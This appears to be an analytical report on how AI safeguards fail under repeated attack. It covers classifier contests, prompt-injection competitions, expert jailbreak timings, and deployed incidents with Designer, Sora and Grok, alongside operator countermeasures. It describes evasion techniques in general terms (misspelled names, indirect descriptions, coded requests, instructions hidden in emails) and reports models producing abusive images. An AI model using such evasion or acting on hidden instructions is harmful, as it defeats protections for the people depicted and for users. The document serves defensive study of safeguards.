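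Retraining also made the classifier wrongly flag more harmless comments. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 82% to 86% after three rounds, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%. In 1,000 comments, about 91 of them offensive as in the test set, the retrained classifier would catch about four more offensive comments than the original and wrongly flag about 31 harmless ones instead of 13.

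### Paid annotators and motivated crowds

Everyone who faced a classifier in these experiments was trying to fool it, whereas many members of the public just type what they want to say. The workers who had no classifier to beat are probably closer to the public. The original classifier missed about 40% of the test-set messages from their first two batches, compared with 74% when workers were trying to get past it.

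On the other hand, a determined user may try far harder than a paid worker. Dinan's workers earned points with no cash value, and half the time the researchers suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese. Someone who wants to threaten a particular person or sell drugs has a stronger reason to continue after two failures. But that person also risks a ban and needs a particular audience to understand the message, while Dinan's workers only had to satisfy other workers.

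The biggest difference between these experiments and a real crowd is that nobody stops a real crowd from copying what works. In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues found that some annotators were reusing a sentence that had fooled the classifier and changing only the group it insulted. The researchers banned these templates because they wanted varied training data. If 30% of attempts copied something already known to pass, a 19% miss rate on fresh attempts would become about 43% overall until the operator next updated the classifier.

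Copying would also give the operator many examples of the same trick, which should make that trick easier to find and train against. The harm from copying therefore depends on whether users spread a successful variant faster than the operator can respond. Experiments with a fixed number of messages per round cannot measure either speed.

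## Contests and paid testing of language-model safeguards

AI companies look for weaknesses in their language models' safeguards by paying people to attack them, in private bounty programmes or open contests. Organisers count the attempts, participants and successes, and some leave the safeguards unchanged throughout. Contests are therefore the closest thing to a measured exposure curve, but organisers mostly publish totals, which give only one or two points on the curve.

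### Checking an answer while the model writes it

An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. Chatbots display text as they generate it, so an output classifier that ran only on the finished answer would either delay the reply or flag harmful text after the user had seen it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that checks an answer while it is being generated. After every token (a word or part of a word), an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates at the ends of four successive sentences are 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, the user will already have seen the first three sentences and perhaps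 part of the fourth, and the system can't take them back.

A single high estimate stops an answer, so long answers are more likely to cause false alarms. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a high estimate, the classifier would cut off about 1% of harmless answers that are 1,000 tokens long. One of Anthropic's later designs averages the estimates for neighbouring tokens, so a single high one is less likely to stop an answer.

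Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model then writes training questions and answers for each category, and software translates and rewords them and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks.

An output classifier that checks only the answer can't detect when an innocent word stands for a forbidden one. But a chatbot user, unlike two friends with a private code, normally has to explain the code to the model in the same conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question.

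Disguises also make the model worse at its task. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a multiple-choice test of advanced science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Both are large losses for someone who needs correct instructions, but the difference between them suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

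### Anthropic's first tests

Anthropic ran contests to find universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a given system to answer most forbidden requests. The company considers these especially dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. Its first results came from three separate tests.

| | Prototype | Improved version | Public demonstration |
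|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked it | 183 active bounty hunters | Software, with 10,000 generated prompts | 339 members of the public |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | – | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of prompts succeeded (86% without classifiers) | Four people answered every question, one with a universal jailbreak |
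| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not reported |
| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% | Not reported |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

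None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. The easiest question was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four. A similar spread of difficulty makes the share of unbroken targets fall slowly.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. A software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded this case because the classifier had worked correctly. It would still count toward the miss rate of the whole system, since the user received the text.

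The prototype was too strict for commercial use because it refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it refused harmless chemistry questions noticeably more often.

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that the company did not change the classifiers during the week, so the filter was fixed. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

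If these four successes had been equally likely to come at any time in the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%, so the chance of success almost certainly rose during the week. Contestants learned from their failures and needed time to work through eight levels. Anthropic also increased the incentive on 5 February by announcing prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. In the demonstration, an unchanged filter failed after more exposure, but the effect of learning can't be separated from that of the prizes.

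The contestants' success rate depends on how success is defined. All 339 people in Anthropic's count passed the first question, about 1.2% passed all eight, and 0.3% found an undisputed universal jailbreak. The count seems to exclude people who failed the first question.

The prototype may have been no stronger than the demonstration system, even though testers found no universal jailbreaks for it. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is that testers spent 4,720 hours on the prototype. At the demonstration's average rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would find none in that time about 28% of the time.

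### The 2026 versions

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities" in each. These are attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Bounty hunters tested all four systems, one of which was the company's rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
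|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two-stage check saves money by running a lightweight classifier on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious conversations. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. This saves even more because the model already computes that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

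The fall in cost is much better established than the fall in vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems in the table were equally strong, chance would give the newer one a result at least this good about 15% of the time. The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a gap at least that large between them and the oldest system less than 5% of the time. These calculations treat the vulnerabilities as independent, although one person may have found several. The prizes and half of the questions also changed between tests.

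Cunningham and colleagues report in their abstract that the production version refused 0.05% of traffic, and they contrast this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the production version. Some refusals were presumably justified, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the production version wrongly refused.

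Bounty hunters found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail. By their own estimates, these took an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours' work, and none on the two-stage check or the production version. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage check, with substantial effort and automated tools.

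FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has since compared several companies' products by the estimated cost of breaking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions in July, so the gap reflects the systems more than differences between testers.

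### Instructions hidden in ordinary documents

Two of the largest public contests concerned AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or making purchases. An attacker may use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent takes a forbidden action, which is easier to verify than whether a piece of writing is harmful.

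The security company Gray Swan held one of these contests from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. They used both direct chat and hidden instructions, and got every model to break every rule the organisers tested.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper reports a success rate of 12.7% because it divides by sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. The average participant made about 900 attempts and succeeded 31 times, but we can't tell from these averages whether a few experts found most of the attacks. The models had no separate filters around them, so the contest's figures mostly measure the models' own training.

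OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, after contestants had practised on other models. The paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on o3. A newly released safeguard may likewise face users who already have practice at evading others.

The contest has since become a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and a new three-week public bounty. If the organisers included the same old model in every round, they could see whether the share of attack attempts that succeeded against it rose.

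### Few attempts succeed, but many teams do

Microsoft's contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), did include filters. A simulated assistant read a user's email, and contestants wrote emails intended to make it send a message the user had not requested. They knew how the defences worked, and after each attempt they learned which stages they had passed.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. The table shows what happened to the emails the assistant retrieved.

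| | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant tried to send an email | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient and text were both correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 undetected emails in the last row were complete successes, about 0.8% of all submissions. Most submissions would have failed even without a filter, so the filters' miss rate is better estimated from the 24,400 that would have worked. About 12% of those got through. That figure may be too high, since some versions of the task had no detector and counted every submission as undetected.

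Detected emails made the assistant act 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected ones, though some of the undetected emails were not attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, because hiding an instruction from the filter can also make the model less likely to follow it. People who disguise insults face a similar trade-off with their readers.

The success rate is very different when counted by team. In one scenario with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that attacked a text classifier eventually beat it. The share fell to 32% when another language model checked the emails, and to 17% with all the defences combined.

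Teams that beat the text classifier failed an average of 89 times first, and those that beat the language-model judge failed an average of 506 times. These averages omit teams that never succeeded. The number of failures also varied widely between teams. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, but for the text classifier it was 426, nearly five times the average. Some teams probably reused methods from earlier levels and succeeded quickly, while others needed hundreds or thousands of attempts.

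### An unchanged detector against later attacks

Before the second phase in March and April 2025, Microsoft updated the classifiers and added a blocklist that recognised paraphrases of earlier attacks. The new phase drew 90,916 submissions, and none beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. Because Microsoft made several changes at once, we can't tell which mattered most.

Abdelnabi and colleagues then ran the same detectors on attacks from both phases, using only emails that had made the assistant try to send a message. TaskTracker, one of the detectors, looks for changes in a language model's internal activity when the model reads an email.

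| Unchanged detector | Missed in phase 1 | Missed in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, older version | 40% | 58% |
| Text classifier, newer version | 32% | 51% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 24% | 10% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 12% | 0.2% |

The text classifiers' miss rates rose considerably, as one would expect if the contestants had switched to subtler wording. TaskTracker's miss rates fell over the same period, so more exposure does not necessarily raise the miss rate of every fixed filter. The contest's design may also explain part of the difference, because the second phase used only two of the four original email scenarios and its blocklist ruled out the old attacks.

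The combined detectors caught up to 99.8% of the phase 1 attacks, but on 1,000 real business emails they had a false alarm rate of 10%, compared with 0% for the text classifier alone.

### Attacks that work on other models

Gray Swan's organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attack per rule, models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules. With ten, most models broke nearly all of them. These rates are much higher than the contest's 3.4% because the test used only proven attacks. They are closer to the chance that a copied jailbreak works than to the chance that a new attempt does.

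Attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company often had similar weaknesses. One general-purpose attack, with only the request changed, broke 58% of the rules on one Gemini model and 33% on two models from other companies. Users who find a jailbreak for one product may therefore provide one to users of another.

The attacks in Microsoft's collection also worked on other models without any adjustment, succeeding 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5. They succeeded 32% of the time against a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, although older tests, which mostly relied on a few templates, had put that model's failure rate below 5%. A safeguard can do well on such tests and still fail against the wider variety of attacks that hundreds of people devise.

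Newer models were harder to beat. When GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 could not revise attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

### How long experts need

The British government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system they have tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes on one leading system, because a publicly known method still worked. On another, released six months later, they needed over seven hours and a new method.

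These times vary greatly with the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few dangerous subjects, so a long time for biological misuse is weak evidence of how well a product filters other content, such as instructions for fraud.

More capable models are not reliably safer. Across the models in the Gray Swan contest, scores on an advanced science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

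In 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This test and the earlier one that took seven hours covered different subjects, so we can't conclude from them that safeguards had stopped improving.

Expert hours are also hard to convert into attempts, because automation can fit far more attempts into an hour than an expert could type. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending one system thousands of automated questions until its safeguards failed.

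### From contestants to ordinary users

Contest success rates are a poor estimate of the miss rate in normal use, because prizes attract skilled people and almost everything they type is an attempt to break the system. The results also depend on which accounts are counted. Cunningham and colleagues left out accounts whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since some people may have joined the bounty programme just to use the model. Including those accounts would have lowered the number of vulnerabilities per query.

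Contests also make the attacker's job easier. In the public demonstration, people learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were correct. Microsoft imposed no penalty for failed attempts, whereas a company can ban a customer who keeps triggering its filters.

In other respects, contests may underestimate the danger. Sharma and colleagues point out that bounty hunters were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to seek a better one. Some of the best reports also scored well by padding their answers or making the question more harmless, so the attackers had partly beaten the grader rather than the classifiers.

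The share of contestants who succeeded can't be applied to the public as a whole, but it can help estimate the danger from a skilled minority. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one in 10,000 is as skilled and persistent as the people in Anthropic's demonstration. If 4 in 339 of those 10,000 people succeeded, about 120 would get detailed answers to all eight questions. That number would be the same even if the safeguards blocked nearly every harmful request from the other users.

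### Blocking a whole family of attacks

The 120 people in this example might share what they found. Contests measure this sharing poorly because contestants competing for prizes have good reason to keep their methods secret until they win. An operator can limit the damage by updating the classifier quickly.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well an operator could block a family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used six families of attack and three language models, each with a classifier that screened the user's input. Their best method had three steps:

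1. Take one successful jailbreak from each family.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks aimed at other forbidden requests.
3. Retrain the classifier on these examples and on harmless messages, then adjust its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

The retrained classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks from the same families more than 240-fold, and that of attacks from variants it had not seen more than 15-fold. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 1.3% when Peng and colleagues used the generated examples and 12% when they simply repeated the original ones.

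Peng and colleagues also had a language model write regular expressions, the patterns used in many blocklists. These worked well against the original attack families but much less well against the new variants. Retraining on successful attacks had also helped hate-speech classifiers, though people kept finding new ways to evade them. Peng and colleagues prepared their variants in advance, so their experiment doesn't show how well attackers would do after studying the retrained classifier.

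Suppose people try a shared jailbreak 1,000 times a day and half of the attempts work. An operator that updates its safeguards after one day allows 500 successes, while one that takes 30 days allows 15,000. If the update reduced successes 240-fold, about two a day would remain. If everyone switched to a variant and the reduction was only 15-fold, about 33 a day would remain.

All this assumes that the operator notices the jailbreak. In the experiment, a language model identified harmful answers afterwards, but a real company might miss an unfamiliar code or take weeks to find it. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid updates are not enough if one harmful answer can cause great damage. Such updates help most when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the operator can then intervene partway through.

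Developers have since made such updates after outside tests. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that findings from British and American government testers led Anthropic to change the design of its classifiers and improve particular filters. OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. It also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the AI Security Institute from checking whether the final version was harder to break.

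## Deployed AI products: incidents, operators' responses and what carries over

A released AI product may face millions of users for years, whereas a contest lasts a few weeks and its organisers record every attempt. Outsiders usually learn of a product's failure only when the results spread online. The best-documented failures involve image and video generators. In some cases people got around a filter, but in others there was hardly any filter, so we can learn little about evasion from those.

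### Microsoft Designer and a misspelled name

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew over 45 million views on the social network X before X removed them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to the forum 4chan and a group on the messaging app Telegram, where people were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator.

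Microsoft's rules prohibited sexual images, and Designer blocked some names and explicit words. Users got past it by misspelling Swift's name or using her nicknames, and by describing sex acts in inoffensive words, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem*. These tricks are old, but they have less of a drawback here than in a chat room, where some readers won't understand a disguised insult. When someone disguises a name in a request to an image generator, only the model has to interpret it, and the picture comes out undisguised.

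It isn't clear how long the filter lasted before someone found a spelling that got past it. After that, others could easily copy it, because members of the Telegram group often shared their prompts, according to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*.

By 29 January Microsoft had strengthened its filtering of prompts, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Forum users complained that requests for celebrities now produced "generic girls", according to B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes*. These complaints are decent evidence that the fix worked at first, though anyone who had found a new spelling had good reason to keep quiet. Microsoft later blocked more prompts after an employee supplied further evidence that Designer's safeguards were failing, Neowin reported. The first fix clearly hadn't covered everything, though this doesn't prove that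 the original trick worked again.

X responded more crudely, by blocking searches for Swift's name. This also stopped her fans from finding ordinary posts about her.

### Sora 2 and protected characters

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 at the end of September 2025. Within a day, users had made videos of Ronald McDonald in a dating show and Tony Soprano in a video game, according to Gizmodo's *The First 24 Hours of Sora 2*. OpenAI allowed copyrighted characters unless the owner had asked it to exclude them, so these users hadn't evaded anything.

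Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the criticism on 3 October, according to Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement*. The company soon reversed the rule, so that Sora would generate a protected character only if the owner had agreed. Although this nominally replaced a blocklist with an allowlist, the software still had to recognise a protected character in a request before it could refuse, so a description it didn't recognise would pass, as it would with a blocklist.

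Users quickly found such descriptions. The California Tech's *The 'Wild West of the Internet' Returns* (2025) reported on 21 October, 18 days after Altman's statement, that people were still getting around the restrictions. In 404 Media's tests, Sora refused requests that named a Nintendo game, a television cartoon and a political streamer. It produced recognisable versions of all three when the reporter referred to them indirectly, although the streamer's likeness was imperfect.

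Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts failed, so outsiders can't calculate a miss rate. The other signs of scale are anecdotal. Many videos on a Reddit forum about Sora were jailbreaks, posted with the prompts that had produced them. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* reports that Warner Bros. Discovery complained that characters from "Rick and Morty" were appearing despite the safeguards. Users got around other rules too. The detection company Copyleaks found videos in which public figures seemed to use racial slurs, according to *Sora users trick platform into creating racist celeb videos*.

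The new safeguards stopped plain requests but not disguised ones, and they also blocked some harmless ones. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that, eight days after the launch, users were complaining that Sora refused all sorts of requests, including some for public-domain characters.

### Grok, where users could simply ask

The largest of these incidents involved very little evasion. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies publicly when users mention it. In late 2025 people began asking it to undress the women in other users' photographs. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European research group AI Forensics, concludes that users "did not need to circumvent the system" because simple requests worked.

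Demand rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, including 101 as probably showing children, The Decoder reported. Scaling these counts up to all the images Grok made gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

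The number of images rose fourteenfold, while the sexualised share apparently changed much less. AI Forensics had already found people in minimal clothing in 53% of images collected between 25 December and 1 January. The definitions differ, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but most of the growth in abuse came from the growth in requests.

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. Verified accounts had made 22% of the images until then, so if they kept making as many, this restriction alone would have cut the total by 78%. A week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. By 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had already fallen below 10%. On the same assumption about paying users, the smaller total and the lower share would together have cut the number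 of such images at least 24-fold. CIR's *Grok'd* concluded that even basic safeguards can be effective.

Conger and colleagues found that, after the fix, Grok's X account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The fall from 82% to 67% could well be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time. Like the Anti-Defamation League's test of usernames, this test used plain violations,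 so it doesn't show how any of the four systems would handle disguised ones.

In June, Grok's site was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In July, a British member of parliament asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). Vergnolle, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), argues that the safeguards had been "removed, or never built", rather than missing by accident. She cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026, while the European Commission's investigation of X was still open.

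### What operators do besides filtering

The expected number of harmful outputs is the number of violating attempts multiplied by the miss rate. Filters reduce the miss rate, but operators can also reduce the number of attempts or the harm from each miss.

Banning accounts reduces attempts. Microsoft warned Designer's users that they could lose access after repeated violations. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing and the operator closes an account after three refusals, a user with one account has about a 3% chance of success. A user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance, but would need 34 accounts. At least some users seem to worry about bans, since the one who told 404 Media about the Sora jailbreaks asked to remain anonymous for fear of losing access.

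Strict bans also punish innocent users when the filter makes mistakes. If it wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000, about 8% of people who send 1,000 harmless requests will be refused three times and lose their accounts. An operator could avoid most of these wrongful bans by having someone read the refused requests before closing an account.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a day. They barely affect someone who wants one picture, but they slow down anyone who needs hundreds of attempts to find a weakness. People can get around rate limits and bans by opening more accounts, so both work better if new accounts are hard to get.

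Identity checks make accounts harder to get. X restricted Grok's image generation to subscribers with payment details on file, whom the company could in theory identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that this wasn't convincing because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Determined abusers can do that, but many of the people who mentioned Grok in public replies were apparently making no effort to hide. CIR found full or partial location data for 20 of the most prolific accounts. It also found that prolific accounts produced a substantial share of the abuse, so action against a small number of people could have prevented a lot of it.

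Monitoring after the fact can catch what the filter missed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes hidden data in every video about its origin, and internal tools that trace a video or its sound back to Sora. Many videos also carried a moving watermark with the creator's name. People who upload a photograph of someone must declare that they have that person's consent. They can easily lie, but they can't then claim they misunderstood the requirement. Tracing helps an operator find the account responsible and the prompt that got past the filter, but it can't recall copies that other people have already made.

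### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to make the model less able to produce the forbidden content. 404 Media argues that OpenAI can't really solve Sora's copyright problem any other way, because the model can reproduce a cartoon only if it was trained on that cartoon. Retraining without such material would be very expensive and might ruin the product.

The argument goes a little too far, because an operator can check finished videos without changing the model. 404 Media itself considers that more effective than filtering prompts, though it costs more. But removing material from the training data is harder than it sounds, because a model can combine things it learned separately. It can make a sexual image of Swift if it has learned from ordinary pictures of her and from pictures of nudity, even if no picture contained both. Deleting every forbidden image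 from the training data would therefore not remove the ability.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this approach with hacking, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

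That is a real reduction, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Other improvements to the model increased its hacking ability far more than the cuts reduced it. A model that is good at programming in general can probably work out much of what Moonshot left out.

Moonshot had a particular reason to change the model itself, because it was about to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's output filter. The developer can't ban those users, see their attempts or send them an updated classifier. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, but Forkast notes that people can quickly remove these too. In tests described there, Kimi K3 attempted offensive hacking even with its safeguards in place.

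Open models also can't be recalled. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute has warned that these models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An operator that filters its own product perfectly may therefore achieve little if a downloadable model can do what the filter blocks, although the filter still stops people who lack the skill or computers to run such a model.

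### Holding back a release

A company can keep a product off the market until its filters are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

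Some news coverage confused this pause with a separate six-week delay. That delay concerned the training of the company's next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The pause in general release depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length.

The pause came even though Anthropic's classifiers had done well in paid testing. One fairly successful attack in 198,000 queries was a good result in that testing, but a popular product may receive that many queries within minutes. Each miss is also more harmful when the model is more capable, so a filter that was adequate for an older model may be inadequate for its successor even if it misses no more often.

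Amodei did not publish the standard or the classifiers' results, so outsiders can't judge how far short the classifiers fell. Holding back a model also protects the public only while no competitor offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will lead other companies to adopt similar practices, but he also proposes legislation, so he evidently doesn't expect example alone to be enough.

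### How far the comparison with word filters holds

The people who screen license plates see about seven characters and no context, so they can't tell whether LUVTOFU is about food. A classifier for AI output can use the whole answer and the question that led to it, which resolves many ambiguities. The advantage is greater with images. Misspelling Swift's name may fool a filter on prompts, but the spelling makes no difference to a filter that examines the picture. A picture that looks too little like her for a good classifier to recognise probably won't be much use for harassing her either.

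The advantage is smaller when only one person needs to understand the text, because that user can request it in code or in separate pieces. But the exchange often includes an explanation of the code, which a classifier can use if it processes the whole exchange.

AI companies can also link attempts to accounts, which a forum can't do when people post anonymously. A licensing agency can identify people at least as well, because it knows the name, address and car of everyone who applies for a plate. But an AI company can notice when the same person has tried ten spellings, while an agency often has no record of the spellings a driver checked online before applying.

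A third advantage is that the company can update its filter for every user at once. Microsoft changed Designer within days of the Swift images going viral, while one Texas plate stayed on the road for 35 years. But an update affects only future requests. Tens of millions of people might already have seen the pictures by the time Microsoft acted, and the company had learned of the problem from journalists.

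Evaders have gained at least as much from the change in technology. Texas received about 85,000 requests for personalised plates in 2021, while Grok at its peak was making that many images about every four hours. A person can write a program that sends thousands of differently worded requests, whereas a driver must fill in a form and pay a fee for each plate. Even repeating the same request can eventually work.

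Much AI output is also private. Other drivers may complain about an offensive plate, but someone who gets instructions for a crime from a chatbot has no reason to report it. Grok's replies on X were public, so outsiders could count them, and X acted within about two weeks. The private app and website remained open much longer. Privacy may not be the main reason, since xAI had deliberately introduced an adult-content mode there in 2025, but researchers could not have sampled private images in the same way.

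Even when outputs are private, the operator can review a random sample of them, as Pinterest does with posts, although the sample will probably contain none of the rarest violations.

Finally, a successful prompt is easier to share than a successful plate because thousands of people can use the same prompt on the same day. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* describes how people repeatedly organise and create abuse on Telegram, then distribute it on X. Public sharing also helps the defender, because OpenAI's staff could read the jailbreaks on Reddit too. Closed groups are more dangerous because a jailbreak that only a few hundred people know may work for months.

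Some of these differences would raise an AI product's miss rate and others would lower it, so we can't estimate that rate from evidence about word filters. But some of its lessons carry over. Designer and Sora both refused a plain name and accepted a disguised one, much as Twitch's AutoMod did with many sensitive terms. In each case, the filter checked something the user could easily change.

### Why severity matters

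The same miss rate can be excellent for one kind of content and unacceptable for another. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of violating attempts. If people make a million attempts a year to create rude pictures, 1,000 get through. Most operators would be very happy with that thousandfold reduction, and nobody would care much that at least one miss is practically certain.

Now suppose the forbidden output is a complete and accurate set of instructions for a biological weapon, and there are only 1,000 attempts a year.

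| Miss rate | Expected misses per year | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

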